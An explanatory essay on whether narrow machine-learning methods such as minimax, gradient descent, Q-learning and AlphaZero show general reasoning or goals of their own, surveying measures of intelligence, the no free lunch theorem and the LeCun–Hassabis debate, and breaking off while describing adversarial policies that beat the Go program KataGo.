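# Whether narrow machine learning methods contain general reasoning or pursue goals of their own

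## How search, optimisation and learning methods work

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program finds patterns in data, so that people do not have to write every rule by hand. Together with search and optimisation, it underlies programs that play chess, classify photographs, predict protein shapes and write text. People usually call these methods narrow because designers aim each one at a single measurable task, such as winning a game or guessing the next word. But some of the resulting programs can handle a very wide range of work, so the label does not settle whether they contain general reasoning or pursue goals of their own.

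Two questions arise about these methods and anything they produce. The first is whether any of them shows general reasoning, which means working out solutions to new kinds of problem, beyond those its makers built or trained it for. The second is whether any of them has a goal of its own, which means one that it pursues flexibly and that is not simply the measure its designers supplied or an instruction from a user. A program could reason broadly without having any goals, and a very simple program could, at least in principle, pursue a goal of its own with hardly any reasoning.

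It also matters whether the question is about a method, a trained system or a product. The method is the algorithm that searches, optimises or learns. The trained system is the network or program that a learning method produces. The product is what a company builds around that system for users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The method behind GPT-5 is a procedure for adjusting numbers that could also have produced a spam filter.

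Policy documents tend to call the trained system an "AI model" and to keep "AI system" for the product, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an integrated setup of one or more models and other components. The boundary is less firm than this suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, regulations, standards and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of a system as of a model, and many definitions of a model referred back to the system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus an interface and whatever else surrounds it.

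A finding about ChatGPT need not hold for the network inside it, or for the algorithm that trained the network. In one case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over obscene output. The court placed the fault with the application, not the underlying model, because the application's own components had drawn the output from the model. Goal pursuit can also arise at the level of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "scaffolding", extra software that gives models memory and tools, as what allows them to plan ahead and pursue goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) suggests that artificial systems could be agents, but applies this suggestion to particular implementations, not to algorithms.

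### Search

A search method works through possible choices and keeps the one with the best score. The classic example for two-player games is minimax, which Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Minimax lists the moves open to each side in turn, then works backwards from the end of each sequence of moves, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for it.

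In a small example from Plaat, a program can make move A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions has a number, and higher numbers are better for the program. The replies to A lead to 6, 1 and 2; the replies to B lead to 3, 4 and 2; the replies to C lead to 1, 6 and 5. The opponent will choose the lowest number available, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. Minimax returns B, with a value of 2, even though A and C could each lead to a 6, because an opponent who plays well will never allow those positions.

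A program doesn't have to check every reply. Once it has found that B is worth 2, it turns to C, where the first reply leads to 1. C can then be worth at most 1, less than B, so the program can skip C's other two replies without changing the answer. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. It is useful because the number of final positions grows as *w* to the power *d*, for *w* moves per turn and *d* turns. In the best case, pruning reduces the count to roughly its square root, so a million positions become about a thousand.

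Even that is not enough for chess, which has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions. Chess programs therefore stop searching at some depth and use a formula called an evaluation function to score the unfinished position. Traditional evaluation functions add up features such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. People chose the features by hand. The team behind Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spent years refining theirs.

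In minimax, the objective is the score at the end of each line of play, which comes from the rules of the game or from the people who wrote the evaluation function. The algorithm can choose only the move. If the sign of every score were reversed, the same code would search just as thoroughly for a way to lose. Minimax represents positions, legal moves and scores, but not why a win is worth having or anything else outside the game.

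Minimax needs a quick and fairly reliable way to score unfinished positions, and researchers did not find one for the board game Go. Go also has around 200 moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, gets round both difficulties by sampling. It builds a tree of positions from the current one, in rounds of four steps. In *selection*, the program moves down the tree from the top, using a formula to choose among the moves. In *expansion*, it adds one new position. In the *playout*, it plays random moves from there until the game ends. In *backpropagation*, it goes back up the same path, adding one to each position's visit count and, if the playout ended in a win, one to its win count.

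The usual selection formula, known as UCT, gives each move *j* the value

$$U_j = \frac{w_j}{v_j} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v_j}}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the number of wins recorded for the move, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the number of visits to it, and *V* is the number of visits to the position the move is played from. The programmer sets the constant *c*. The fraction on the left favours moves that have done well so far. The term on the right favours moves that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as a move is visited more often.

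Plaat follows a short run with *c* set to 1 and two opening moves, *a* and *b*. The first playout goes through *a* and wins. The second goes through *b* and loses. The formula then gives *a* a score of 1/1 + √(ln 2 / 1), which is 1.83, and *b* a score of 0/1 plus the same root, which is 0.83. The third playout goes through *a* and wins again. In the fourth round, *a* has dropped to 1.74 because the search has visited it twice, while *b* has risen to 1.05, so the search still selects *a*. Because a move's score rises while it goes unvisited, early success for one move never permanently rules out another. If every playout through *a* kept winning, the two values would cross after ten visits in all, at about 1.51 each, and the eleventh playout would go back to *b*.

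A typical Monte Carlo tree search runs for 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and then plays the move with the most visits. With enough rounds, its values converge on those of minimax, as Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006. The rules of the game supply the objective, which is a win or a loss at the end. During a search, the method may vary which parts of the tree it grows. It stores only the positions and two counts for each, so it records that games passing through a move tended to end well but does not represent why the move is good.

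### Optimisation

Game search returns a move and then starts over on the next turn. In machine learning, optimisation adjusts numbers to make a measured quantity as low or as high as possible. Nearly all neural networks rely on an optimisation method called gradient descent.

A simple example of gradient descent uses a model that multiplies its input *x* by a single adjustable number, or weight, *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 1, the input is 2, and the right answer is 6. The model outputs 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. Gradient descent then calculates the slope of the squared error, which is how fast that error changes as *w* changes. The slope is 2*x*(*wx* − target), or 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising *w* would lower the error. The method moves *w* in the opposite direction to the slope, by the size of the slope multiplied by a fraction called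 the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The output rises to 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Another step brings *w* to 2.92 and the squared error to about 0.03, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

The learning rate has to be chosen carefully. At 0.25, the first step would overshoot to *w* = 5, where the output is 10 and the squared error is 16 again. The next step would return the weight to 1, and it would alternate between the two values for ever. A large network has billions of weights instead of one. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for each weight, which is then adjusted in the same way.

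The designers choose the error measure, called a loss or cost function, and the examples used to compute it. Gradient descent changes only the weights, and its calculations are the same whether the numbers represent pixels or prices. It computes the slope of the error at the current weights, takes a step downhill, and repeats, without planning a route to the lowest error.

After two steps, the trained system is the rule "multiply by 2.92". The squared error, the target and the learning rate are parts of the training program and do not appear in the rule. Training a system to lower a loss does not by itself give the system the goal of lowering that loss. A large network might develop such a goal, but that claim would need its own evidence.

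Evolutionary search reaches a similar result without using slopes. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, discards the worst and makes new ones by altering the survivors at random. Suppose the population for the same problem consists of the weights 0, 1, 2.5 and 4, with squared errors of 36, 16, 1 and 4. Selection keeps 2.5 and 4, and each produces one altered copy. Adding 0.3 to the copy of 2.5 gives 2.8, with an error of 0.16, while adding 0.5 to the copy of 4 gives 4.5, with an error of 9. The method cannot predict which random changes will reduce the error. The next round of selection will keep only 2.8 and 2.5. Many versions also combine two survivors to make a new candidate.

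The designers supply a fitness score, here the squared error, where lower is better, and an encoding that defines what a candidate looks like and how it may change. Because the method needs only the scores, it can work on things whose slope nobody can calculate, such as a computer program or the shape of an aerial. Plaat notes that some game programmers have used it to set the weights in a hand-made evaluation function. The method does not represent why one candidate outscored another, or any target it is working towards. Scores in the population tend to improve because the method discards the worse candidates.

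### Learning

A learning method applies an optimiser to data or experience to produce a system that does well on new inputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, compares this to fitting a curve through points on a graph. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs is a function that maps these numbers to 0 or 1, and training means finding parameters that make the function fit the data.

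Developers hold back part of the data as a test set because a network could memorise every training example and still fail on new ones. A good result on the test set shows that the system can handle new instances of the same task. Machine learning researchers usually call this generalisation. It is much narrower than general reasoning, which involves new kinds of task.

In **supervised learning**, every example comes with the correct answer. Butlin describes the training of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The training program draws an image, and the network assigns a probability to each category. The program then compares these probabilities with the image's label and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent. Suppose the image shows a panda and the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.2. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability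 given to the correct answer, which here is 1.61. If adjusting the weights raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

When a network is trained to classify labelled images, its designers choose the loss function, and the people who label the images decide what counts as the right answer for each one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Butlin points out that the examples form an unordered set and that the network's output for one image has no effect on which image comes next. Calling a panda a bear raises the loss on that image only, so this kind of training does not reward an answer for leading to an easier question later.

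**Self-supervised learning** removes the need for labellers by hiding part of the data and using the hidden part as the answer. With text, the usual task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" yields five exercises, from predicting "cat" given "The" to predicting "mat" given "The cat sat on the". The loss is calculated in the same way as for the panda. A network that gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that word, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

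Developers can train a model to predict words using any text, so they can do it on an enormous scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training for a general-purpose model exposes it to billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The designers choose the prediction task and the collection of text. The text itself supplies the correct answers, though few of the people who wrote it had machine learning in mind. The training method can change only the model's weights. It scores each prediction against existing text, so it never represents a reader or any effect the predicted word might have on one. It also contains no definition of grammar, chess or chemistry. If a network ends up with some grasp of these subjects, it is because that grasp helped with prediction.

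**Reinforcement learning** trains a system without showing it the correct actions. The system takes an action in its current state, then receives a number called a reward and moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Plaat uses a standard exercise in which a program drives a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The program loses 1 point for every step, gains 20 for delivering the passenger, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place.

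The difficulty is that a good action may earn nothing when the program takes it. Q-learning deals with this by keeping an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones, and the step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

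Suppose the old estimate is 2, the action brings a reward of 0, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, that value counts as 9, which is 7 more than the old estimate. A step size of 0.5 closes half the gap, so the estimate rises from 2 to 5.5 even though the action brought no reward.

Credit for a reward travels backwards, one action at a time, along the chain of actions that led to it. For example, if an earlier action with an estimate of 1 earns no reward but leads to the state where 5.5 is now the best value available, its estimate becomes 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 5.5 − 1), or about 2.98.

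A program that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find a better one, so it must sometimes try others. The simplest scheme is to take a random action some fixed share of the time, perhaps one time in ten. The update still uses the highest estimate in the new state, whichever action the program takes there, so random exploration does not lower the estimates.

The designers supply the objective as a reward, as they did for the taxi. The method adjusts its estimates of future reward, and the policy changes with them. In the simplest version, the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, so the taxi world, with 500 states and six actions, has 3,000 entries. The table contains predictions of reward but no description of the world. It can show that moving north from a given state has tended to lead to reward, but not where the taxi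 will be after two moves north. Researchers call such methods model-free. Other reinforcement learning methods are model-based, which means they look ahead using rules or a learned simulation of how one state leads to another.

Reinforcement learning differs most from supervised and unsupervised learning in that its systems affect the source of their future inputs, and training rewards them for exploiting this. Butlin calls the result instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later, and considers it enough for a minimal kind of agency. Judging that claim requires first defining what a goal is.

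Current chat products use all three kinds of learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first train the model on text by self-supervised learning, then refine it with supervised examples and reinforcement learning. The reward may come from people's preferences between outputs, or from an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct. Such a model is therefore trained on several objectives in succession, set by different people for different reasons.

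### How AlphaZero joins search and learning

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a useful example because its parts are clearly separate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how its neural network and Monte Carlo tree search improve each other.

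AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and returns a probability for every move and a number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses the probabilities during selection, so that it first visits moves the network rates highly. It then sends the network's estimate of the result back up the tree, replacing the random playout to the end of the game that older programs used.

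During training the program ran 800 of these simulations before every move. Suppose the network gives three sensible moves in some position probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search explores the first move, finds a strong reply to it, and then explores the second more. By the end the visit counts are 200, 520 and 80. Dividing these by 800 gives a new policy for the position of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The new policy is usually better because the search has tried the moves out against the actual rules and averaged many of the network's estimates. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in single estimates tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree.

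The program chooses its moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the result is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ by gradient descent on the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's estimate of it. If the player to move went on to win and the network had estimated 0.4, this term is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The second term compares the network's probabilities **p** with the search's probabilities **π**. For the three moves above, this term is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.86 if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly. The last term discourages very large weights.

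So the network learns to give, in a single run from input to output (a forward pass), the answer that the search took 800 simulations to reach. The next search uses the improved network, so it explores more promising moves and reaches better answers, which become the new training targets. The method as a whole is reinforcement learning, because the program learns from its own games and their results. Within this loop, though, the network's training closely resembles supervised learning, with the search's answers as the targets.

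The chess version of DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training on a large bank of processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss. It needed to examine only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because training had made its search far more selective.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the complete rules of each game, which its search used to simulate moves and score finished games. They matched the network's input and output to the shape of the board, scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and set a rule for games that ran too long. They gave it no openings or advice on strategy. Its objective was the result of the game. Training could change the network's weights, and the search could change which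 lines it examined. Nothing in this setup represented an opponent's state of mind or any outcome beyond the end of the game.

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm, with almost identical settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The training method is therefore more general than the networks it produced, each of which plays only one game.

Part of AlphaZero's look-ahead is easy to locate, because programmers wrote the tree search by hand and it runs outside the network. For the closely related AlphaGo Zero, Plaat reports that using the search instead of the bare network added around 2,000 Elo points. A lead of 400 points already means that the stronger side can expect about ten times the weaker side's score. It is harder to tell what happens inside the bare network. The loss rewards the network for matching the conclusions of a search, regardless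 of how it reaches them. The network might rely on a vast stock of patterns or on some internal computation that resembles looking ahead. Both could yield the same loss, so researchers have had to examine a network's internal computation to tell them apart, as they have done with Leela, an open-source chess program trained like AlphaZero.

### Tools for looking inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below using learned weights, then passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Some layers use attention, an operation that computes how much information each position in the input, such as a word in a sentence or a square on a board, draws from every other position.

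*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes three ways of examining such a network, all of which researchers have used on Leela. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the square on which a later move will land, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network does not necessarily use it. In activation patching, researchers test whether the network uses the information. They replace part of the internal activity with activity from another input, such as the same chess position with one piece removed, and measure how far the output shifts. In ablation, they switch a part off, for instance by setting a single attention link between two squares to zero, and use any drop in performance to identify what that part contributed.

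## What makes a system narrow or general

People call a system narrow for at least three reasons. Its objective may be narrow, as when designers reward a program only for winning at chess. Its competence may be narrow, meaning it does well on only one task or a small family of tasks. Or its ability to learn may be narrow, so that no amount of practice would enable it to do a new kind of task.

A system can easily be narrow in one of these respects and general in another. A language model is first trained on the narrow objective of predicting the next token, but ends up with wide competence. A school leaver may have few skills yet be able to learn bookkeeping or plumbing within a year or two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by competence alone, as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It also calls this competence "jagged", because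 leading systems could answer expert-level science questions while struggling to count the objects in a picture. General reasoning requires more than competence at many tasks, since a system might have practised all of them.

### Programs that are hard to classify

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957 as a universal problem-solving machine. It compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that would reduce it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The main difference at the start is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. Moving it would remove that difference, but smaller discs are in the way, so GPS makes clearing them a subgoal and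 applies the same procedure to that.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what someone had to supply before the General Problem Solver could begin: a test for the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, a set of actions with the conditions for using them, a set of differences with ways of detecting them, and a table linking each difference to the actions that might reduce it. For the Tower of Hanoi, this takes a few lines. For designing a house, Simon's own example, no one can write a complete specification, because there is no definite test for a good house and the architect may at any moment think of a material or shape that was not on the list.

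Simon wrote that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". The search procedure in GPS was general because it did not refer to any particular puzzle, but it could solve only problems that people had already formalised. Even then, the number of possible combinations soon overwhelmed it.

Simon disagreed that the people who formalised the problems did all the real thinking. He argued that if formalising were the whole difficulty, only the first in a series of similar problems would be hard, and the rest would be trivial. But he granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving a problem its structure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on overcoming the inflexibility of GPS and its sister programs, and spent his last decade on a more general system called Soar.

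AlphaZero's training method is general, but each network it produces plays only one game. A chess network cannot output a move in Go, because each of its 4,672 outputs stands for a way of moving a piece from one square to another. The Go network has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A network also stops learning when training ends, so its ability to learn is as narrow as its competence. DeepMind later adapted the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but its researchers first had to recast that problem as a game, much as users of the General Problem Solver had to recast theirs.

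DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The games share a screen and a joystick, so one network could in principle play them all. DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games but trained a separate network for each. When researchers take a network that has learned one game and train it on another, its score on the first collapses, because gradient descent changes the same weights to suit the new game and nothing in the loss penalizes forgetting the old one. "DQN plays 49 games" is true of the method, but no single network it produced could play them all.

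### Measuring performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define generality without reference to any particular task, or to humans. They surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

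Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score Υ is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in *E*, where each extra bit of *K*(μ) halves an environment's weight.

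An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the available reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about 500 times as much to the score as earning the full reward in the other.

Unequal weighting is unavoidable because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people predict 10. The polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

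Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It gets almost all the reward available in chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They also say that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Humans don't necessarily score well either. Legg and Hutter call the human brain "quite specialised" for handling information from the human senses, and they leave open whether a person would outscore some learning algorithms.

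No program can compute *K* exactly, so nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weighting is more contentious. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But even a 20-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of about a million, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

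The formula also takes the agent's goal as given, because the reward comes from the environment. A high score would show that an agent can obtain many kinds of reward, but not whether it has any goal of its own.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Performance can mislead even when the tests are varied, because developers can raise it by adding training data without making the system much better at generalising. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that only stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, although it would hardly generalise. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat the top human players of the video game Dota 2. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100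 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its being opened to the public.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The average runs over the tasks *T* in a chosen scope. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on solving it. *C* is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is its probability. *GD* stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that cannot be derived from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that handles the training examples. *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution built in at the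 start. *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.2 to reach that skill, and the second needs 1.0. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for the first system and 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, for the second. By this measure, the first is three times as intelligent on this task, even though the two would be evenly matched after training.

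Chollet applies his measure of intelligence to the learner rather than to what it produces. A training algorithm for games counts as an "intelligent system", while the finished network for one game is a "skill program". On this account, it is a category mistake to ask whether AlphaZero's chess network is intelligent, but it makes sense to ask how efficiently the training method turned its built-in rules and millions of practice games into skill.

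These quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so they are no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's. Chollet doesn't present the definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

### The no free lunch theorem

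A 1990s theorem by David Wolpert seems to rule out general learners. It shows that every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on unseen examples if all possible problems count equally. That accuracy is 50% when there are two possible labels.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled 0 or 1. A target is a complete set of correct labels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible targets. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. In the table below, one learner guesses that C has the same label as B, and a contrarian guesses the opposite.

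| A | B | C (unseen) | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no other rule could do better. Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, two targets remain, one with C as 0 and one with C as 1, so any guess about C is right for one and wrong for the other. With more inputs, the same is true of each unseen input, so the examples give no information about the unseen labels.

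The result depends on treating all eight targets as equally likely. Suppose the two uniform targets, 000 and 111, each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The learner that copies B is now right two-thirds of the time, and the contrarian one-third. A learner can beat chance across many problems if its built-in assumptions match the targets that tend to occur in them.

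Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real machine learning problems are not drawn uniformly at random. Almost all uniformly random data lacks patterns that could be used to compress it. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in a million. Using trained networks as compression programs, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real datasets so much that they could reject a uniform random origin with extremely high confidence.

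They also found that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained image-recognition networks on these pictures, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and a mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of that success.

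Another experiment measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formula became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

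This is good evidence that one learning method can suit many kinds of problem. It is weaker evidence about trained systems, because the image networks learned each table separately, as DQN did with its games. The simplest rule that fits the data can also be wrong. In an example from Chollet, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is "true if above zero", which fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down.

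### Is human intelligence general?

In a podcast interview, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the generality of human minds is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder covered the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which LeCun wrote with three co-authors, makes his case at length and responds to Hassabis.

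One objection is that the idea of generality is circular, because people define it by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. This is a fair objection to definitions of general AI as whatever matches a human. It does not apply to Legg and Hutter's scale, which is defined without reference to humans.

The next premise is that evolution shaped human abilities for survival, which is why people find walking easy and chess hard, although the reverse is true for computers. The main example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever. Programs that beat him easily are not especially difficult to write, so Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is not good at chess by any objective standard. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because people lack the memory to search a large tree of moves. This shows a limit on how well humans can play chess, but it is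 weak evidence about how many different things they can learn, which is what most people mean by calling them general.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a human, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people overlook this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Hassabis largely concedes the first point, agreeing that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning.

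Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem against definitions of general AI that cover every computable task, arguing that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This argument is weaker because it treats tasks as if they had nothing in common, whereas learning one often helps with another when they share structure. They acknowledge such cases, but stress that tasks can also compete for the same weights, which worsens performance on each.

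Hassabis instead calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is far from obvious for brains, and irrelevant when time and memory are limited.

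Their argument is stronger. The condition "given enough time" is far too loose, because a program that tried every possible program in turn until one fitted the data would also qualify. Legg and Hutter had already observed that eventually succeeding by trying a vast number of solutions might not take much intelligence.

Hassabis's other argument is stronger. People invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with finite brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans adapt well only to the tasks they evolved to do.

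Much of the remaining disagreement is about which tasks the word "general" should cover. Humans are narrow relative to everything computable, but remarkably broad relative to the tasks people encounter or invent. Chollet accepts both claims and compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can climb Everest, but they would be useless on Venus. He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider limited generality a contradiction in terms.

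The two sides disagree more about Carlsen than about the chess engine that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that the engine is good at chess and Carlsen is not, and they don't consider narrowness a defect in a tool. But they want AI research to aim for systems that learn new tasks quickly, and a finished engine learns none. By that measure, the credit belongs to whatever produced the engine, whether a team of programmers or a method like AlphaZero's. By Hassabis's definition, the engine is narrow however well it plays, because more time and memory would deepen its search but never teach it Go. By the same definition, Carlsen would be general even if he lost every game to the engine, because he could learn Go or write a chess engine.

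## How far specialised systems carry over to new tasks

A network trained only on Go cannot play chess. It is harder to say how well it plays in Go positions unlike those in its training. The best evidence comes from attacks on KataGo, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started with random weights, played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would, but the attacker's search used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves. The team could run that network on any position but never used its weights.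 A random player would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so the team began with early, weak versions and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and it found a more serious weakness.

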